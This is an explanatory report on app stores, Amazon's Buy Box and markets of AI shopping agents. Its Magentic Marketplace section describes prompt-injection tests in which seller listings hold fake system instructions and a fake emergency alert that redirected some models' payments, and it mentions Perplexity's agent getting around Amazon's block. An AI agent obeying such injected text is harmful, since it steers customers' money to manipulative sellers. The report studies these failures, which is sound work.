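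How much safer Play was depends on the measure. Kotzias and colleagues calculated each channel's risk from distinct app files, so a bad file counted once however many phones it reached. By that measure, other app stores were about five times as risky as Play. By installs, they were a little over twice as risky, while files opened by hand and preloaded software were nearly 20 times as risky. Some people who opened files by hand may have wanted the app anyway, for instance because it did something Play's rules forbid.

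As a rough estimate from these shares, closing every other channel would have cut unwanted installs by about 23%, assuming all installs then carried Play's level of risk. Halving the risk on Play alone would have cut them by about 34%. The estimate does not account for the likelihood that malware makers who lost their other channels would try harder to get into Play. It also counts all unwanted apps as equally harmful, although an app that steals bank passwords does far more damage than one that shows too many advertisements.

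A competing store need not be much worse than the official one. In Amazon's store, 0.7% of files were unwanted, almost the same share as in Play, and the share was 0.9% in the store run by the phone maker Vivo. It was 10.5% in the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% in Huawei's store. So the quality of a store's checks mattered more than whether it was the official store.

The phones belonged to customers of one security company, and few of them were in China, where Google Play is restricted. The researchers could also check only 13% of the app files against antivirus products and treated the rest as clean, so the true rates were probably higher.

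Google's more recent *Android developer verification* (2026) reports a starker figure, with over 90 times more malware found from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That figure covers malware alone, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier one. But Google is also assessing its own work. If its scanners miss a malicious app, the app can enter Play and then count as clean. Both sources indicate that sideloading is riskier, but the factor of 90 is much less certain.

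### Registering every Android developer

Google is now extending one of Play's checks to nearly all Android apps. Its developer verification rule requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register each app, even if they never use Google's store. Google aims to stop people it has caught spreading malware from returning under another name. Kotzias and colleagues found that one developer with flagged apps had used at least six accounts on Play.

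The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google began with seven stores, including its own and those of Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. Simons (2026) reported in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the global rollout starts in January 2027 and will gradually cover every source of apps on certified Android phones.

Users can still install apps from unregistered developers, but only after a slow procedure. They must turn on an option in the developer settings, unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone, wait 24 hours and return to the settings to give final permission, either for a week or indefinitely. The delay makes it harder for a scammer to talk someone through an installation over the phone. Experienced users can avoid the wait by installing from a computer with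 a programming tool, and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing official identification.

Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installs. Little will therefore change for most people. But the rest could matter a lot for safety, because files opened by hand made up 0.7% of installs in the 2019 data but about a tenth of unwanted installs.

Identity checks will not stop every fraudulent developer. Apple has long required developers to identify themselves, and it still closed 193,000 accounts for suspected fraud in one year. A criminal can buy or steal an identity, although doing so repeatedly costs money.

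The rule also gives Google power over apps it does not distribute. Rival stores can run their own checks, but Google can now make an app in any of them much harder to install by refusing or cancelling its developer's registration. *Garder Android ouvert*, from the Keep Android Open campaign, says that the rule threatens F-Droid, a long-established catalogue of open-source apps, and that users will have no way to refuse it. The second claim is exaggerated, because users can still install unregistered apps if they wait a day and click through warnings. But a developer whose users must do this will probably lose most of them.

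### Which protections need a single store

Apple defends its exclusive store mainly on security grounds. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who decided the Epic case in California in 2021, accepted part of this argument. MacStories quotes her finding that "completely unrestricted sideloading would increase malware infections". She also found that a central store improved security in a narrow sense, mainly by preventing social engineering (tricking people into installing something harmful).

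Reviewing an app and distributing it are separate jobs. In its *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Apple already does something similar on Macs, where developers can offer software on their own websites after Apple has scanned it for malware and approved it, a process it calls notarization. Apple's head of software testified that Macs had an unacceptable amount of malware, but the court gave this testimony little weight because he had no data comparing notarized Mac software with iPhone apps.

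Most technical protections do not need a single store. Google's Play Protect scans apps on Android phones wherever they came from. In 2025 it identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play and blocked 266 million risky installation attempts. A platform can verify developers' identities without controlling distribution, and Apple needed only control of the certificate to act against Facebook. The phone's operating system, not the store, stops one app from reading another's data or using the camera without permission.

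iPhones also rely on signing to prevent bypass. In one month in 2026, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved alternatives.

Human judgement is harder to separate from the store. In the European Union, where Apple must allow other stores, Apple still notarizes every iPhone app, checking that it works as described and contains no known malware. It leaves other decisions about content to each store. In February 2025 an alternative store, AltStore PAL, began offering a pornography app to European iPhone users. Apple had notarized the app but objected strongly to its release. A single store can enforce one set of content standards on every phone, but whether a phone company should do so is a separate question from whether it should check for malware.

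The strongest argument for an exclusive app store is that it protects against social engineering. A scammer cannot persuade someone to allow unapproved apps on a phone that has no setting for it. Google instead uses delays and warnings, and it also prevents users from turning off Play Protect during a phone call. The new waiting period is too recent to show how well this works. Even if these measures stopped every scam that uses unapproved apps, some scams would still pass review and reach the official stores, where people may be less suspicious.

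### Commissions and outside payment

Exclusivity also protects Apple's income. Apple has traditionally taken 30% of sales of digital goods inside apps, or 15% from smaller developers and from subscriptions after their first year. Google's commissions were similar. Apple required developers to use its payment system and prohibited them from telling users, inside the app, about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere, a restriction regulators call anti-steering. Without it, a developer could benefit from the store but send its customers to a website to pay.

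Epic challenged the system in August 2020 by adding its own payment option to *Fortnite*, and Apple and Google both removed the game. Epic lost most of its case against Apple in 2021, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that it had not proved Apple was an illegal monopolist. But she ruled that the anti-steering rule broke California's competition law and ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways to pay.

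Apple complied in January 2024 by allowing links and charging a 27% commission on purchases people made within a week of following one. Developers also have to pay a card processor around 3%, so selling through a link would save them almost nothing. Apple restricted the design of the links and showed users a full-page warning. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

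In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. She found that it had wilfully disregarded her order and referred the matter to prosecutors to consider a criminal investigation, as MacStories' *A Breach of Trust* reported. She also barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases made through outside links. Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app added links within days, and *Fortnite* returned to the American App Store in May.

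In December 2025, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but reversed the complete ban on commissions, which would let Apple seek a reasonable charge. Apple then appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear the case but limited it to one legal question (iClarified, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*, June 2026). Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In November, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the court to uphold the finding, as did companies including Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

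The dispute shows how an operator can comply with an access rule but set prices that make the access worthless. A regulator that orders a routing layer to grant access may therefore also have to regulate the layer's fees.

An operator's power extends beyond commerce. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after the US Justice Department asked it to. The department said the app endangered officers, while its developer said it was protected speech. Because there was no other practical way to install the app on an American iPhone, Apple's decision cut off all new users.

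### What happens when other stores are allowed

Epic had already tried to use Android's openness to bypass Google Play. In 2018 it launched *Fortnite* on Android through its own website and Samsung's store. *Fortnite* was one of the most popular games in the world, so it had a better chance of succeeding this way than almost any other app. Epic gave in after two years, having "realized that Google Play was the only hope" of reaching users, according to the appeals court's opinion, which Google (2025) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court.

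Google had helped to keep that alternative weak. In December 2023 a jury found that it had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, partly through deals with phone makers and developers. The trial court's three-year order, which an appeals court upheld in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, prohibits Google from giving phone makers, carriers and developers certain benefits in exchange for favouring Play. The court also ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Play and give them access to Play's catalogue. In March 2026 Google announced a worldwide settlement with Epic, lower commissions and a programme to make approved rival stores easier to install.

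Epic won its main claims against Google, which had the more open system, and lost them against Apple, which had the closed one. The cases had different market definitions, and only the Google case went to a jury. But Google had also made deals to weaken the competition its system allowed, while Apple had never allowed that competition.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow alternative app stores on the iPhone, and Europeans have been able to install apps from them since March 2024. Apple initially charged large developers €0.50 for each user's first install of an app in a year, after the first million, even if the app came from another store. It later announced that a 5% commission on digital sales would replace that fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could steer users to cheaper offers. About €430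 million of Google's July 2026 fine was for similar restrictions on Play.

Permitting alternative app stores has not been enough to create strong competitors. Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative iPhone stores in Europe, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. Users also had little reason to look for another store because the App Store came with the phone and already had nearly every app they wanted. Allcott and colleagues found a similar pattern in their search experiment.

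### Fake ratings, bought installs and copies

Customers still have to find an app once it is listed. Stores rank apps partly by popularity and ratings, so developers have an incentive to fake both. Of the 1.3 billion ratings and reviews that Apple processed in 2025, it blocked nearly 195 million as fraudulent, or about 15%. It also kept 7,800 deceptive apps out of its search results and 11,500 off its charts. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings, including some meant to lower a competitor's score. These figures, like those for App Review, leave out what the companies missed.

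Developers can also pay people to install an app. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) studied services that offer small rewards for installing an app and then completing tasks, such as opening an account or making a purchase. The tasks make the new users look active, so the scheme works even when a ranking counts engagement as well as downloads. The campaigns appeared to improve apps' standing in Play and to help their developers raise money from investors. The researchers found that Google only weakly enforced its policies against the practice.

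Paying for installs is not always deceptive. Phone makers and carriers earn commissions by offering apps when someone sets up a new phone, and companies such as Netflix and Spotify have gained users this way. Kotzias and colleagues found that 0.3% of the files from two such services were unwanted, a lower share than Play's. These installs can still distort rankings because they add to an app's popularity without any improvement in the app.

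Copycat apps exploit the reputation of someone else's product. When OpenAI released its video app Sora in late 2025, more than a dozen apps with Sora in their names appeared in the App Store, some of them older apps that had been renamed. Together they had about 300,000 installs, according to the research firm Appfigures, and one rose high in the charts before Apple acted. A reviewer who checks only for malware would have no reason to reject such a copy.

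Copies can be more dangerous outside the official stores. Kotzias and colleagues found software signed with publicly available test keys on about 1.8 million of the phones they studied, including apps that used the names of WhatsApp and *Minecraft*. Anyone can sign an app with those keys, so the signature doesn't identify who made it. Google Play refuses such apps, and here a simple rule at admission works well.

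### A possible App Store for AI agents

Apple may now apply its App Store model to AI agents. On December 6, 2026, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the company had discussed a kind of App Store for agents. *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one version in which downloading an iPhone app would also install an agent from the same developer, which Siri could call on. Apple has not announced such a store, and Gurman doubted that this "legacy approach to software" would help it catch up with its rivals.

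The arrangement would give developers an easy way to distribute agents, because people already have their apps. It would also let Apple control which agent is used for a request, in addition to which agents are listed. Today, someone who wants a taxi chooses which app to open from those Apple has allowed in the store. If the same person asks Siri for a taxi, Siri may choose among the agents on the phone. A developer could then pass App Review, reach millions of phones and still receive no requests.

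Agents would also be harder for App Review to check than apps. A reviewer can open most of an app's screens, but an agent's behaviour depends on what people ask it and on the model behind it, which the developer can replace on its own server after approval. The 59,000 apps that changed after review in 2025 suggest that Apple would have to keep testing agents for as long as it listed them.

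## Amazon: one algorithm picks the default seller

Amazon sells goods in its online store and lets independent sellers do the same. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon gathers their offers on one page, and an algorithm chooses which one to place beside the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Sellers call this spot the Buy Box, and Amazon now calls the chosen offer the Featured Offer. Shoppers who press either button buy from the chosen seller, often without noticing the others.

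The Buy Box resembles a router for AI agents more closely than a page of search results does. Once a shopper has chosen a product, Amazon's algorithm scores the available offers and gives the sale to the winning seller unless the shopper picks another. A search engine returns a ranked list, which influences the user's choice but doesn't make it for them. Amazon's task is easier than an agent router's because all the offers are supposed to be for the same item. Its algorithm mainly has to compare price, delivery and service, whereas an agent router must also judge whether an agent can do the job.

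### How an offer wins

Amazon's *Maximize your sales potential with the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box)*, a guide for sellers, describes the main criteria. Featured prices, including shipping, are usually at or below the lowest alternative. Fast or free delivery helps, and running out of stock can rule an offer out. Sellers pay nothing extra to be featured, but they need a professional account at $39.99 a month. Those who ship their own orders should also meet four targets:

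| Measure of service | Target |
|---|---|
| Orders with signs of poor service, over 60 days | under 1% |
| Orders shipped late | under 4% |
| Orders the seller cancels before shipping | under 2.5% |
| Packages with valid tracking | over 95% |

Sellers can instead pay Amazon to store and deliver their goods through Fulfilment by Amazon. They get fast delivery and Amazon handles customer service, so buying this one service helps with several criteria at once.

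The algorithm may favour these sellers beyond that. The Arizona Attorney General (2024) alleged that it often picks Amazon's own offer, or one that Amazon delivers, over a cheaper offer with the same delivery time. The news organisation ProPublica reported a similar pattern in 2016, after checking 250 popular products. In about three quarters of cases, the box went to Amazon or to a seller using its services, even when much cheaper offers were available. ProPublica's result could partly reflect some shoppers' willingness to pay more for faster delivery. Arizona's allegation is harder to explain that way because it concerns offers with equal delivery times, but no court has yet tested it.

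Amazon does not publish the weights. When a seller asked on its European forum why an offer costing 40% more had won, an Amazon employee replied that the criteria were internal and the reasons could not be shared (*Why does Amazon give te buy box to an offer*). In Chen, Mislove and Wilson's *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), a model trained on public information about competing offers still predicted the winner with roughly 75% to 85% accuracy, and price was among the most important factors.

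Nearly 98% of Amazon purchases go through the box, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company (FTC, 2023). Older estimates were lower, including one of about 80% in a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives. The FTC's figure appears to include products with only one seller, where the algorithm has no choice to make, so it overstates how many orders the algorithm steers from one seller to another. It still shows how few people look past the default.

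### Lower prices on other websites

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies. One of their main claims is that Amazon penalizes sellers who charge less on other websites. According to the law firm Vinson & Elkins, the FTC alleges that Amazon monitors prices across the internet and disqualifies these sellers from the Buy Box. The FTC also says Amazon can bury their products in its search results.

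This could raise prices on other sites. Suppose a seller wants $15 for an item after fees. Amazon's fees are $5 and another site's are $2, so the seller charges $20 on Amazon and $17 on the other site. Amazon notices the lower price and takes away the Buy Box. The seller can now cut its Amazon price to $17 and keep only $12 per sale, or raise its price on the other site to $20. If most of its customers are on Amazon, it will probably raise the other price. Shoppers on the other site then pay $3 more, and that site gains no price advantage from its lower fees.

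Amazon replied in 2023 that, like any shop, it does not want to promote a bad deal. It argued that the lawsuit would force it to feature higher prices, which would hurt its customers.

The two sides agree on much of how the policy works. In its guide for sellers, Amazon says that a price can be too high to be featured and advises them to match or beat the "competitive external price". The two sides disagree about how sellers respond. If sellers mostly cut their prices on Amazon, the policy helps shoppers, but if they mostly raise them elsewhere, it protects Amazon from cheaper rivals. Both could happen for different products, so a court would have to look at how sellers set prices.

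Amazon can exert this pressure without removing a seller from its store. When it features no offer, the page has no button for buying directly, and shoppers must first open a list of all the options. The FTC says fewer than 3% of purchases come from offers outside the box, so a seller that loses the box may lose most of its sales.

In 2024 Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The trial, originally planned for October 2026, is now set for March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*). In February 2026 the FTC accused Amazon executives of hiding evidence by using self-deleting Signal messages, an accusation Amazon called "reckless" (Law360). California is pursuing similar claims in a separate case, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon*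 says that some merchants must "compensate" Amazon if other stores lower their prices.

### Europe's second offer

The European Commission addressed the default more directly. In December 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Amazon and closed two investigations without a fine. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to stop using their private sales data to help its own retail business. It also agreed to display a second offer whenever one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. Shoppers must get the same information about both offers and be able to buy either in the same way.

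Amazon has to keep the second offer for seven years. The Buy Box commitments do not cover Italy, whose competition authority had already imposed its own remedies.

There is little public evidence on how many orders the second offer wins. The Commission evidently saw a risk that shoppers would ignore it, since the commitments provide for a review if the offer attracts too little attention. Evidence on defaults also suggests a modest effect. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, asking people to choose a search engine moved very few of them away from Google. But the second offer could do better than a choice screen, because shoppers can judge a lower price at a glance, while learning whether another search engine is good takes time. The same algorithm may also choose the second offer, in which case a bias in its scoring could affect both offers.

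### Amazon's own brands in search results

Amazon also sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and ranks them against other companies' products in its search results. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record the search results shown to a panel of shoppers. It compared the positions of Amazon's brands with those of other products that had similar observable characteristics, such as price and customer ratings. Amazon's brands ranked higher, with an advantage 30% to 60% as large as the one products gained from paid placement.

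*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) used a similar comparison and found almost no favouritism. Only one of its eleven samples, drawn from three countries, showed a preference for Amazon, and that preference was weak. In some of the others, independent sellers' products ranked higher than their characteristics justified. The results may differ because the studies covered different searches and products, so neither establishes how Amazon ranks its brands in general.

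Even a consistent gap would not prove that buyers lose. Amazon has data that outside researchers lack, including how often customers return or reorder a product. If shoppers like Amazon Basics batteries for reasons that price and ratings do not capture, a ranking based only on shoppers' preferences would still put those batteries higher. The gap could also come from a deliberate bonus for Amazon's brands. In the shopping case against Google, the Commission had a clearer basis for its finding, because Google had exempted its own service from algorithms that demoted rivals.

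The same three economists later ran a field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), in which their extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. Those shoppers mostly switched to similar products and did not go to other retailers. This suggests that close substitutes were usually available, so ranking Amazon's brands lower would probably do most shoppers little harm. It also suggests that people don't stay on Amazon for its brands. The experiment could not show whether favouring those brands discourages other companies from developing products.

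### Fake reviews and counterfeits

Sellers on Amazon buy fake reviews, as some app developers do. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups, typically by refunding the purchase. Ratings and sales rose for a time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for newer products. The paper concluded that sellers used the tactic mainly for low-quality products, so it led shoppers to worse purchases.

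Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. It also reported seizing over 15 million counterfeit items that year and blocking more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to report them. Like the app stores' totals, the 99% figure omits fakes that nobody noticed.

Because Amazon groups offers by product, a counterfeiter can list a fake on a genuine product's page, undercut the legitimate sellers and win the Buy Box. The fake then benefits from the genuine product's reviews. An algorithm that rewards low prices makes this worse unless Amazon checks that the goods are authentic. A router for agents would have the same problem if it treated two agents as interchangeable because their descriptions matched.

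Dangerous products also end up for sale on Amazon. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* found 4,152 items on the site that federal agencies had declared unsafe or banned, or that had deceptive labels. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was legally responsible for recalling hazardous goods that it stores and ships for other sellers. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. The ruling would give Amazon a stronger financial reason to check what it delivers, but the company has challenged it.

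### Perplexity's shopping agent

An AI agent that shops for a customer could weaken Amazon's control over selection by opening the full list of offers every time, comparing prices with other shops and ignoring advertisements. Amazon has tried to keep such agents out.

Amazon's main dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser, already logged in to Amazon, carries them out.

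In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer accused the company of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon also argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak customers' data. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

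Perplexity responded that its agent does only what a person with a browser could do, and likened it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of protecting its income from advertising and upselling, as PPC Land reported. Amazon does have a commercial interest here, since it sells advertising in its search results and offers its own shopping assistants, including Buy For Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites.

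The security argument is reasonable, because an attacker who took over an agent logged in to a customer's account could do serious damage. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could trace such incidents more easily, but it could also easily block any outside agent, including those that find customers better deals. Amazon's worry that agents will choose poorly has some basis too, since AI buyers have shown their own biases in tests, but customers can decide whether to take that risk.

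Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, but higher courts stayed the order before it took effect. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order, reasoning that the agent is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. It wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", and in September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

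The ruling is narrow. It does not require Amazon to let agents in, and an agent might still break the hacking laws if its maker's servers connect directly to Amazon. The court also noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026) discusses this point with the law professor Eric Goldman in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

Amazon has since shifted its argument to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the district court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, an AI agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If its contract claims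 succeed, Amazon could exclude outside agents through the terms customers must accept to shop there.

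## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market of buying and selling agents

Perplexity's assistant shops on a website that Amazon built for people. Sellers could also use agents to answer questions, make offers and take payment. In October 2025 Microsoft published *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of a market where both buyers and sellers use agents. The researchers changed the search system, the sellers' descriptions or the order of the results, and measured how well customers' agents bought. Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a real platform.

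### How the market works

The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent that runs on a language model. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in the other. The researchers generated all of them, including their menus, prices and amenities. The agents have five actions:

- **Search.** A customer's agent sends a query and gets back a list of businesses, with their names and descriptions.
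- **Message.** Agents on either side ask and answer questions, for example about parking.
- **Propose.** A business's agent offers an order, listing the items, quantities and prices.
- **Pay.** The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.
- **Receive.** An agent collects the messages waiting for it.

One central server handles every search, message and payment. The simulated routing layer therefore has 100% coverage, and nobody can bypass it.

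Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. The researchers score a purchase by its utility to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $11 on average, so its value to her is $22. If her agent orders it for $12 from a restaurant with both amenities, her utility is $22 × 1 − $12 = $10. If the agent orders it for $9 from a restaurant without outdoor seating, her utility is $22 × 0 − $9 = −$9, which is $19 lower even though she paid $3 less.

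Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the loss from a near miss, since most people would get some enjoyment from flautas eaten indoors.

### Search quality and the length of the shortlist

The researchers compared two kinds of search. With ordinary keyword search, an agent wrote its own queries and paged through lists of ten businesses, matched on menu items. With "perfect search", it received the three businesses that best matched the customer's request. For comparison, they also calculated the results of four simple rules that involve no agents:

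- pick at random among businesses with the right menu;
- pick the cheapest business with the right menu, ignoring amenities;
- pick at random among businesses with the right menu and amenities;
- pick the cheapest business that meets every requirement, which gives the highest possible welfare.

With keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than either rule that ignored amenities. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum welfare and beat a random pick among fully suitable businesses. Much of the welfare they lost with keyword search was therefore due to the search. Some small models had other problems. The open model Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped without paying or bought far more than the customer needed.

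Perfect search was possible only because the researchers knew every customer's needs and every business's true features. A real operator has to work from a loosely worded request and descriptions written by suppliers. In tests by Wu and colleagues, such searches fell far short of perfect. An operator that came close to perfect search would also make most of the decision, because it would cut 300 businesses to three before the customer's agent saw any.

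The researchers then varied the number of keyword results from 3 to 100, and longer lists made every model's purchases worse. The welfare figures below are approximate and come from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the study. The highest possible score was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% |
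| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% |

*(Bansal and colleagues give the exact percentages for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. The other two follow from the rounded figures. Microsoft's text puts GPT-5 at 1,400 with 100 results, but its chart and the 44% fall both imply about 1,100.)*

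The length of the list also changed which model looked best. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-4o when both had three results, but achieved less than half of GPT-4o's welfare when both had 100.

The longer list includes the best three results, so an agent could ignore the other 97. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw, but some of them chose badly. According to Microsoft, Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 100 messages per customer and still did worse than it did with a short list.

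Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the text the model has to keep track of and bring in poor proposals early, which agents tend to accept. They think the effect may come from the limits of current agents and from their own market design. Li's experiment with growing skill libraries is consistent with this hypothesis. GPT-5 might also have done better with its full reasoning turned on.

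If the effect holds in real markets, an operator has good reason to limit its shortlists to a few suppliers. That would help customers, but it would also make a place on the list more valuable and leave more suppliers with no chance of a sale.

### List position and the first proposal

Bansal and colleagues separately tested the effects of a business appearing first in the search results and being the first to send a proposal, and got very different results.

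Magentic Marketplace tested the effect of list position by changing only the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last position 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. In Microsoft's published results, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 93% of the time and GPT-4o always did.

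Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. That multiple is imprecise because the sample appears to be small. The published percentages are consistent with about 15 purchases per model, so one different choice would change the ratio a great deal. But the preference for the first response is much too strong to be chance.

Accepting the first offer is reasonable if it is good and waiting takes time, but it harms the customer when a better offer would have arrived later. Bansal and colleagues worry that businesses would then invest in faster replies instead of lower prices or better service. A restaurant whose agent answers in one second could regularly beat a cheaper one whose agent takes ten.

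This bias would give a lot of power to whoever delivers the messages. An operator could pass on its own seller's proposal at once and hold back a rival's for a few seconds, or charge businesses for faster delivery. A regulator who checked only the search ranking would find nothing wrong. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), a later paper by researchers behind the Microsoft platform, similarly argues that ranking and evaluation methods designed for human searchers are not enough for studying markets of agents.

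The operator could also remove the advantage by holding all the proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. A developer could achieve something similar by making its agent wait for several offers before paying. Both measures would slow purchases, and they wouldn't help if the agent compared the offers badly.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Businesses write their own descriptions in this market, and nobody checks them. Bansal and colleagues used this to test six conditions. In the control condition, every description was honest. In each of the others, some businesses added one kind of manipulation:

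- **Authority.** Fake credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide.
- **Social proof.** Invented reviews and a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers.
- **Loss aversion.** Warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **Basic prompt injection.** Text disguised as a system instruction, telling customers' agents always to choose this business.
- **Strong prompt injection.** A fake emergency alert claiming that health inspectors had closed one named rival and that the FBI was investigating others.

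Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the fake emergency diverted some of Gemini's payments away from honest restaurants. The prompt injections redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and popularity claims also won extra business from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, two small open models.

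An operator could reduce these problems by screening agents before admitting them. A scanner could reject most descriptions that contain instructions to an AI model, because an honest restaurant has no reason to include any. Fake credentials are harder to catch, since someone has to check each claim with the organisation that supposedly made the award.

### What the simulation leaves out

The agents in these experiments do not learn from past purchases, and the market has no ratings or reviews, so a restaurant that invents a Michelin listing faces no consequences for the lie. In a real market, disappointed customers could leave bad reviews, although sellers could also buy fake reviews, as they do on Amazon.

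The synthetic data also simplifies the choice. The researchers drew each business's prices at random around an average, so a higher price never indicates better food. Real customers care about many differences in quality that this scoring leaves out.

*BazaarBench* (2026) adds some of the missing features. In this simulation, 100 agents buy and sell goods for individual users over 30 simulated days. They run on 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, and they can look up one another's profiles, leave ratings and report bad behaviour. The benchmark counts six types of safety failure and does not repeat the Microsoft study's tests of search results and proposals.

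In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods that belonged to volunteers. Without telling the volunteers, Anthropic gave some of them Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, and others Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The people with Opus got objectively better deals, but those with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. This was a pilot with self-selected participants. If the result holds more widely, an operator could not rely on complaints to find out that agents were buying badly.

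### Position and labels in a mock online store

The Microsoft agents had to search, ask questions and wait for replies. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested only the final choice. They built a mock online store and showed an AI agent a single page with eight products in two rows of four. The agent bought one of them for a customer who had stated no particular preferences.

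The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because they made all of these changes at random, they could estimate how much each feature affected an agent's choice.

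They expressed the estimates as changes in odds. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, or about a 24% chance.

| Model | Favoured places on the page | A 10% chance becomes, with "Sponsored" | A 10% chance becomes, with "Overall Pick" |
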